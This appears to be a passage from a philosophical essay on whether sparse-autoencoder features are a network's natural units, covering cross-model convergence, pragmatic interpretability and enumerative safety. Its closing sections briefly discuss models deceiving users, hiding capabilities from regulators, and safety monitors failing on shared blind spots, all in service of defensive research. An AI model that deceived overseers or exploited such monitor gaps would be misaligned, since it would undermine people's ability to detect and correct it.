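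Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results complicates that conclusion. When they ranked the distances between all pairs of images, vision and language models agreed 51–58% as much as two vision models did. Within single categories, where only details distinguish the images, they agreed 77–85% as much. The argument's first premise is therefore true in a limited form. Vision and language models agree far more than chance about what is broadly alike, but nobody has shown that they are approaching one complete representation.

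### Matching latents between models

Two models can agree about which inputs are alike without having the same features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore compared SAE latents from different language models. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity was most similar on the same tokens. They then tested whether the paired latents' decoder directions were arranged in the same way, using measures that ignore rotation. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close together in the other.

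Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| What the measure compares | Matched latents | Randomly paired latents |
|---|---|---|
| How well linear combinations of the two sets of directions correlate | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Whether the same pairs of latents are close together | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Some groups of related latents also matched well. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, the score on the first measure was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Latents for countries matched in the Pythia models, but in two Gemma models their score was not significantly better than chance.

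These figures describe only the latents that matched best. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. In a comparison of two Llama models, 7% remained and the score on the first measure was 0.3. The models in each comparison also belonged to the same family, because the method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

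Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs find latents for single words even in networks with random weights, so two networks can have matching latents without having learned anything in common. The second step of Lan and colleagues' method partly guards against this, because two independent random networks would place "Paris" and "London" in similar positions relative to each other only by chance.

Agreement between models does less to rule out a bias in SAEs themselves. If two trained networks both represent language and subject, the sparsity penalty may produce a latent for French football in each network's SAE. The two latents would match perfectly, as would their positions relative to other latents, even if neither network used the combination as a unit. Lan and colleagues hypothesize that the latents in different models have similar relations to one another, even if the SAEs divide up the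 activations differently. They don't claim to have found true features.

### The shared-data objection

According to the second premise, networks agree because of structure that any good predictor has to find. Another possible explanation is that they learned from similar data. Most language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token in overlapping collections of internet text. Vision models mostly learn from photographs of things people chose to photograph, at sizes and distances that suit human eyes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

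Huh and colleagues' results show that training affects how much models agree. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. It agreed with them less after further training to sort images into categories.

Defenders can reply that shared data doesn't easily explain agreement between vision and language models, since one kind is trained only on images and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues' best example is colour. They arranged colours by similarity, which they estimated from the colours that occur together in small photographs. Language models trained only on text produced roughly the same arrangement, and both resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

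This is good evidence that models can find the same structure in very different data. But people wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Creatures with other receptors would build different cameras and describe colours differently. The example therefore shows that text and photographs both reflect a pattern in human colour vision, not that every good predictor would arrange colours this way.

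More diverse data could test the second premise better. If convergence is real, it should extend to models that learn from satellite measurements, protein structures or the movements of robots. Huh and colleagues have not yet seen the same level of convergence in every field, and they give robotics as an example. They also think systems built for one narrow task might find shortcuts and not converge at all. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions.

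Even the most diverse collection of data contains only what human instruments recorded, but the structure in it need not be a human invention. A thermometer is a human instrument, yet the chunks of a gas would still share a temperature if nobody had built one. People choose which parts of the world are in the training data, and networks can then find regularities that nobody put there. Shared data does undermine the word "any" in the second premise, because current evidence concerns predictors of one human-scale record. Predictors that learned about the world at a very different scale might need other features.

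Two models can also agree while representing different things. If every photograph of a cow in a collection also shows grass, a model that detects cows and a model that detects grass will group the photographs the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger account of what gives a representation its content, supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlations for shared representations. Testing both models on photographs of cows on beaches would reveal the difference, but researchers have to know which difference to look for.

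### Properties in the world and units in a network

The third premise is a step from what predictors must find to what is natural. Here we need to separate the claim that a property, such as being in French, marks a real division among things in the world from the claim that a network has an internal unit for that property.

Convergence bears more directly on the first claim. If many networks learn to distinguish French from English, the texts must contain a difference that helps with prediction. This doesn't make that difference natural in Lewis's full sense, since models also converge on colours, which are not very natural by the standards of physics. Convergence is better evidence for the kind of naturalness that Weatherson thinks guides prediction.

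Convergence is much weaker evidence for the second claim. Two versions of the football and cooking network could have identical activations but use them differently. In one, later layers use language and subject separately, and in the other, each later unit responds to one combination of the two. Every similarity score between their activations would be perfect, and two SAEs with the same settings and seed would produce the same dictionary, even though the networks compute with different units.

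Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, then check whether the combined network works well. Huh and colleagues count success as evidence for convergence. But the two football networks would pass this test perfectly without any map, because each network's later layers would receive exactly the numbers they normally do.

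Matches between individual neurons are better evidence about units, because a layer's ReLU gives its neurons a special status that doesn't depend on the interpreter. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Amil Dravid and others found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. No SAE was involved, so an SAE's loss can't explain these matches. They support the universality hypothesis for some features, but they show only what activates the neurons, not how later layers use them. To establish that networks share units of computation, researchers would also need to change the matching neurons or latents in several networks and check whether later layers respond in the same way.

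## Choosing features by purpose

Two networks can agree about which texts are alike and still compute with different units, so agreement between models doesn't tell an interpreter which list of features to use. Perhaps the interpreter should use whichever list suits the job. The case for this view runs as follows:

1. Several decompositions of a network fit it about equally well.
2. What decides between them is what an explanation is for and what its user can grasp.
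3. Nothing else makes one decomposition more natural than another.
4. Which features are natural therefore depends on the interpreter.

The argument concerns an interpreter's goals and limits, not conventions that everyone could exchange for others at no cost.

### Levels and rivals

Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of mechanistic explanation to support the claim that several decompositions fit. Philosophers in this field define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Mechanisms often contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of how an animal sees, but it also has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Biologists choose between these levels according to what they want to know, and neither level is more real than the other.

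On this view, a network can have more than one correct level of description, so feature splitting need not be a failure. A latent for base64 text and a latent for digits in base64 text can both be correct, just as "mammal" and "dog" can both describe the same animal.

Not every tie is between accounts at different levels, though. Two accounts of the XOR network differ on whether the two bits are compared before or after the hidden layer. Neither describes the parts of the other, so they are rivals at the same level of detail. A pluralist needs a further reason to accept both.

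Rival explanations may also fit equally well only because researchers have run too few tests. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers underuse behavioural evidence, such as unusual cases and patterns of error typical of a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and we don't know whether it looks up stored answers or works column by column. If its mistakes cluster on sums that require carrying, that favours the column-by-column method. Similarly, the list of animals and the list of fifty variables fit the drawing network equally well until someone asks about a unicorn.

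The number of decompositions that fit "about equally well" therefore depends on the tests, and better tests will eliminate some decompositions. The claim is still plausible for current tests, since two different XOR algorithms passed them in the same network.

### A coarse dictionary and a fine one

Interpreters with different tasks can have good reason to prefer different dictionaries. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and others on how a language model writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. Peng, Movva and colleagues remark that it would have been hard to tell whether the model had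 planned the rhyme if the latent had responded to all animals.

Suppose a coarse dictionary has a single latent for animals, while a fine one has a latent for each of the 50 most common animals. Suppose also that, before looking at the latents, we think the model is equally likely to plan the rhyme or improvise it. The first line mentions a carrot, which might lead the model to represent animals even without a plan, so the animal latent is often active either way.

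| | Coarse: "animal" latent | Fine: "rabbit" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is active if the model plans | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it is active if the model improvises | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability of planning, once we find it active | 60% | 95% |

The fine dictionary is much better for this task. Now suppose someone wants to flag every text about an animal. The coarse dictionary is better for that. Its animal latent catches 98% of these texts and raises a false alarm on 1% of others. The 50 common animals account for only 90% of the texts, so the fine dictionary misses at least 10%. If each of its 50 latents raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other texts, together they may do so on as many as 5%.

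This supports Leask and colleagues' advice to fit a dictionary's size to the task. But the coarse dictionary does better only because the fine one is too small and its errors add up. We could combine accurate latents for every animal into a single animal latent, but we could never recover "rabbit" from "animal". An interpreter with enough storage and patience could therefore use a fine dictionary for both tasks. Whether they prefer the coarse one depends on their limits as well as their goals, and preferring either dictionary doesn't show which units the network uses.

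### What an explanation must satisfy

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with and on what they want to do with the explanation. Being short and accurate isn't enough to make an explanation good. A compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input proves that the output is correct but explains almost nothing to a person.

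Ayonrinde and Jaburi repeat Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the interpreter has to choose how to measure precision. This choice can change which of two explanations ranks higher. Suppose explanation A predicts an activation perfectly on 99% of texts and is off by 1 on the rest, while explanation B is off by 0.2 on every text. A has the lower average squared error (0.01 against 0.04), but B has the lower worst error (0.2 against 1). Someone who studies typical behaviour should prefer A, and someone who has to guarantee a limit on errors should prefer B.

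Interpreters also make assumptions about networks, for example when they pick an SAE design. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, anyone who chooses a TopK design assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

So far this supports the argument for dependence on the interpreter. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that explanations have a target that the interpreter doesn't choose. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

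- Model-level: it explains the network itself, not a larger product built around it, which may include search tools or several networks.
- Ontic: the things it mentions are real. An explanation that says the ether pushed a pen off a desk fails this condition, even if it describes each step.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces the process from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" is a law, whereas an account of faster-vibrating atoms that move further apart gives a mechanism.
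- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the target the ur-explanation, the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An interpreter's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer as well as its final output. They claim that the ur-explanation is unique and that we should be realists about features.

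They defend this by applying a version of Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism twice. First, networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass tests for being representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation didn't approximately match the network's own.

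The argument gives some support to the existence of real structure in a network, but it doesn't support uniqueness. In the football and cooking example, the list of languages and subjects and the list of their combinations both reproduce every activation exactly. If $S$ is this predictive success, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the claims that one list or the other is the network's own, then $S$ is equally likely either way, and

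$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid S)}{P(E_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

The success gives no reason to prefer one list over the other. Neither does the definition of faithfulness, because both lists match the activations perfectly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more convincing when they separate what is true of a network from what people can understand. They consider alien concepts, which would be essential to a network's computation but impossible for any human to understand, even with help. They call the hope that few or none of these exist "explanatory optimism", but they offer no argument that it is true. If a network did have alien concepts, the explanation most useful to us would omit them and so be less accurate. What a user can understand helps determine which explanation to give them, but an explanation's units aren't the ones the network uses just because the user can understand them.

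### Explanation and generalisation

The claim that only purpose makes one decomposition more natural than another is the most doubtful part of the argument. Geiger and colleagues' account of explanation also depends on how the network itself works. They could be read as supporting the claim, because they accept that almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task under some alignment map, and they say that good explanations suit the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them.

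They begin with an undemanding purpose, which is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for here than an algorithm whose variables let us control that behaviour. An alignment map provides this control no matter how contrived it is.

Geiger and colleagues explain why researchers are rarely in that position. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does and want to know what it will do in other cases. They may also want to predict how it will behave after more training. A task such as "summarise this text" has no complete definition, so no list of examples covers it.

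Their main example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. We might suppose that the child judges whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two judgments. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, since the child only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we took to represent sameness represents, at most, sameness within a narrower range of things.

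This prediction works only if the new input reaches the right internal carrier and gives it the right value. Geiger and colleagues think there is little hope of that unless the carriers are "native to how the system works". An algorithm that uses such carriers is likely to be a good guide to new cases.

The XOR network illustrates the difference if we give it whole numbers other than 0 and 1. It still copies both numbers into the hidden layer and answers 1 if they differ, so it answers 1 for (5, 2) and 0 for (5, 5). An interpreter who thinks the layer holds two inputs for later comparison will predict both answers. The map that found an OR algorithm in the same network doesn't help predict them, because it was a lookup table with arbitrary entries for activations that the original inputs and swaps never produced, including (5, 2). The interpreter would have to run the network first to fill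 in the right entry.

However, generalisation to new inputs rules out only the lookup table and doesn't decide between the early and late accounts of the network. The early account, which uses the difference $h_1 - h_2$, extends just as easily if its variable records whether the difference is zero. It then makes the same predictions for (5, 2) and (5, 5) as the late account.

Predicting the effects of further training can require even more facts about the network. Recall the version of the football network with its language number $x$ shrunk from ±1 to ±0.01, which behaves just like the original. Suppose we train a later unit in each network, with output $y = wx$, on a new task. In plain gradient descent, the basic training method for neural networks, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weight in proportion to $x$, so the output changes by

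$$\Delta y = -\eta\,x^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the new task. The factor $x^2$ is 1 in the original network and 0.0001 in the altered one, so the altered network initially learns from language 10,000 times more slowly. (Methods that adjust the step size for each weight can reduce this difference.) Someone who wants only to control the present behaviour can ignore the scale of the activations, but someone who wants to predict the effects of training can't. As Geiger and colleagues note, such predictions also require some knowledge of how the system learns.

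Geiger and colleagues offer some evidence that suitable carriers help with prediction. Huang and others used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model, which helped them predict whether the model would handle variations of a task, such as a question about a price range in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Geiger and colleagues also point to work suggesting that general algorithms gradually replace memorised answers in small networks as they begin to generalise. Both findings give interpreters a reason to look for simple, general algorithms. They don't show that linear maps will suit every case, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

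### Whether "native" is a fact about the network

Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about representation and implementation are closely tied to our explanatory aims. Their argument can also support a realist conclusion, depending on what "native" means.

Calling a carrier native explains why it lets us predict new cases if "native" means that the network itself handles new inputs through that carrier. Our predictions then succeed because the network passes arrows and faces through the same comparison, which it would do even if nobody wanted to predict anything. But if "native" just means that the carrier lets us predict new cases, the label doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. Scholz raised the same problem for Gärdenfors, whose natural concepts were the ones that fit our minds.

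The second reading fits the argument better, since Geiger and colleagues appeal to how networks learn, not only to how well interpreters predict. On this reading, the interpreter's purpose determines which question to ask, such as what the network will do with arrows or what it will learn next. Facts about the network determine which carriers can be used to answer it. For example, changing the interpreter's goals can't make the OR lookup table a good guide to (5, 2).

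Someone who thinks natural features depend on the interpreter can fall back on a weaker claim, that no single list of features is best for every purpose. This is compatible with everything Geiger and colleagues say. If one list did serve every purpose at least as well as any other, the choice of purpose wouldn't matter, and the realist would have all the objectivity they could want. If the lists have different strengths, we have to decide how much each purpose matters before we can rank them overall. Nothing in the network determines that, but the network still determines how well each list serves each purpose.

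### Known and unknown concepts

If dictionaries are tools, we should compare them with other tools for the same job. Peng, Movva and colleagues divide the evidence by whether the researcher knows in advance which concept to look for. Most of the negative results concern known concepts:

| Task | Scale or example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from activations (Kantamneni and others) | 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma-2-9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player | Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even with little or mislabelled data |
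| Detecting a concept in text (Wu and others) | 500 concepts, using Gemma-2-2B | Four simple methods, including a linear classifier and asking a language model, beat the SAE |
| Steering a model's output (Wu and others) | Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to an unrelated question | Prompting and further training both beat the SAE |

These results are serious for anyone who wants to use SAEs as detectors or controls, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find a network's features. An SAE computes its latents from the activation alone, so they can't contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some of what it has. An SAE could therefore recover most of a network's true features and still detect a concept less accurately than a classifier trained on the full activation. Prompting probably works better for steering because companies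 train language models to follow instructions, which has nothing to do with how activations divide into features.

SAEs have done better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a method in which researchers train an SAE on representations of news headlines, select the latents that best predict how many readers click, and use the latents' labels as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers have also used SAE latents to discover that human preference data used to train language models often favoured toxic replies.

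One reason for the difference is that a latent can point researchers to a correct hypothesis even if it misses too many cases to be a good detector. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 headlines express surprise and average 120 clicks, while the rest average 100. A latent for surprise is active on only 300 of the 500, chosen more or less at random, so as a detector it misses 40% of the cases. But headlines that activate it average 120 clicks and the others average about 100.4, so the difference of about 20 clicks is still easy to see. Researchers can then label all the headlines for surprise and test, without the latent, whether surprising headlines get more clicks.

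The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the overall pattern well, but Peng, Movva and colleagues don't claim it is absolute. They cite later work in which SAEs were more competitive at steering when researchers selected latents more carefully, and other work in which SAEs' low cost made them attractive for known concepts.

Successful discovery also doesn't show that latents are the network's own units. The headline study is about readers, and its hypotheses would be just as useful if the network had no features. The rhyming experiment is better evidence because the researchers intervened on the network. They used similar methods to study how a model adds 36 and 59, and found latents for a final digit of 5 and for adding a number near 40 to one near 50. Few people would have thought to test for a rough sum alongside an exact final digit, so a list of candidate features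 was useful even if it wasn't the only possible list.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

After the negative results in early 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. The team then moved towards what is now called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete problem and judge methods by whether they help solve it. If a simple classifier detects harmful requests better than a dictionary does, a pragmatic researcher uses the classifier.

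This is a decision about how to do research, and someone can accept it without thinking that naturalness depends on purpose. A researcher might believe that every network has one true set of features but that finding it is too slow or difficult to be worthwhile. A philosopher might think that all decompositions are relative to purposes and still encourage people to build very large dictionaries for the purposes they suit.

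Some researchers still seek complete explanations. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations. One is pragmatic and tests safety measures on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problems researchers care about. Another is ambitious and aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, as the work on parameter decomposition does. Others study how networks change during training or automate the search for explanations. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. They also list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems. As of late 2026, researchers disagree about strategy, and the practical comparisons have not settled what features are.

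A method may do well on a proxy task for reasons that don't apply to the real problem. For example, a classifier that detects lies in short test questions might rely on something about the questions, and fail when a model misleads a user over a long conversation. A pragmatic researcher therefore needs evidence that a method generalises, and Geiger and colleagues' argument suggests that the network's own carriers matter here.

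### Enumerative safety

Some purposes seem to require the network's complete and true list of features. The most ambitious is enumerative safety, the hope of ruling out dangerous behaviour by listing every feature in a network and checking that none is dangerous, or that the dangerous ones never become active. A list of useful features can't support this, because the network might represent deception even if the list has no feature for it.

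Current dictionaries are far from complete, and a rare but dangerous feature could easily be in the part of the activations that they don't reconstruct. Rare features are also hard to find in any sample. If a feature appears independently and on average once in every 100 million tokens, a sample of ten million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

But completeness and uniqueness are separate requirements, and some safety arguments need only the first. Suppose we know that a dangerous action requires a later unit to receive a signal $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ above 3, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1. If a dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is never further than $\varepsilon$ from the true activation, then

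$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} \;\le\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{h}} + \varepsilon$$

If the reconstructed signal never exceeds 2.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the real signal can't exceed 2.9, and we have ruled out the action. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, the real signal might reach 3.1, so we can't rule it out. Any dictionary with the same limits gives the same guarantee, so the list of languages and subjects would work as well as the list of their combinations. The argument requires a limit on the worst error over every input the network could receive, but researchers usually report the average error over a sample.

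This guarantee also requires us to know which signal is dangerous. Enumerative safety was supposed to reveal dangers that nobody had thought of, and for that purpose the choice of units seems to matter more. A dangerous property might be hidden inside a latent with a harmless label if the listed features mix several properties, but not if they are atomic.

But a list of atomic features can leave out dangerous combinations. In the football network, suppose a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for French football and 0 for the other three kinds of text. If this unit triggers some harmful action, a list containing only French, English, football and cooking would look safe, although it is complete for the layer. A list of combinations would at least contain the trigger, but 1,000 atomic features form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million sets of three, so nobody could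 check them all by reading labels. To rule out danger, we would still have to work out what the later layers do with the features, though a canonical list would make that easier.

Even a complete, perfectly labelled list of a network's features wouldn't tell us which ones to remove. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each withhold information. The first hides from regulators the network's ability to write malicious software. The second keeps public figures' home addresses private. The third holds back a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A search for concealment might flag all three, but only the first is clearly one to remove. We need ethical judgments to tell them apart, whatever the network's natural units are.

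A list of one network's features also leaves out how the network is used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people mostly deal with systems, which may combine a network with tools, repeated sampling or other networks. Networks that are harmless alone might cause harm together, just as a market can crash without any trader intending it.

### What a pragmatist can offer instead

Researchers who doubt that canonical units exist can still make progress on safety with narrower claims. They can start with a particular harmful action, find internal signals that the action depends on, and test whether blocking those signals prevents it on new inputs. This doesn't require a complete list of features, but it does require checking whether the network can produce the same action in another way.

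SAEs are useful in this work mainly for finding leads. Looking for unforeseen dangers means searching for unknown concepts, a kind of task at which SAEs have done relatively well. A researcher can train several dictionaries with different sizes and designs, collect any latents that look worrying, and investigate each one by other means. Differences between the dictionaries help here because one may reveal something another misses, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which is correct before following up a lead.

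Once researchers know what to look for, they can switch to simple classifiers and behavioural tests. Using several monitors helps only if they fail on different inputs. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. Monitors trained on the same examples are more likely to share failures, so combining methods that rely on different evidence is safer.

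This approach can reduce known risks and turn some unknown risks into known ones. It can't prove that no unknown risks remain, which is what enumerative safety was meant to do. A pragmatist has to accept that limit or look for guarantees that depend on worst-case errors and on the computation in later layers. The interpreter would choose which danger to rule out, but the guarantee would be true or false of the network regardless of what the interpreter wanted.
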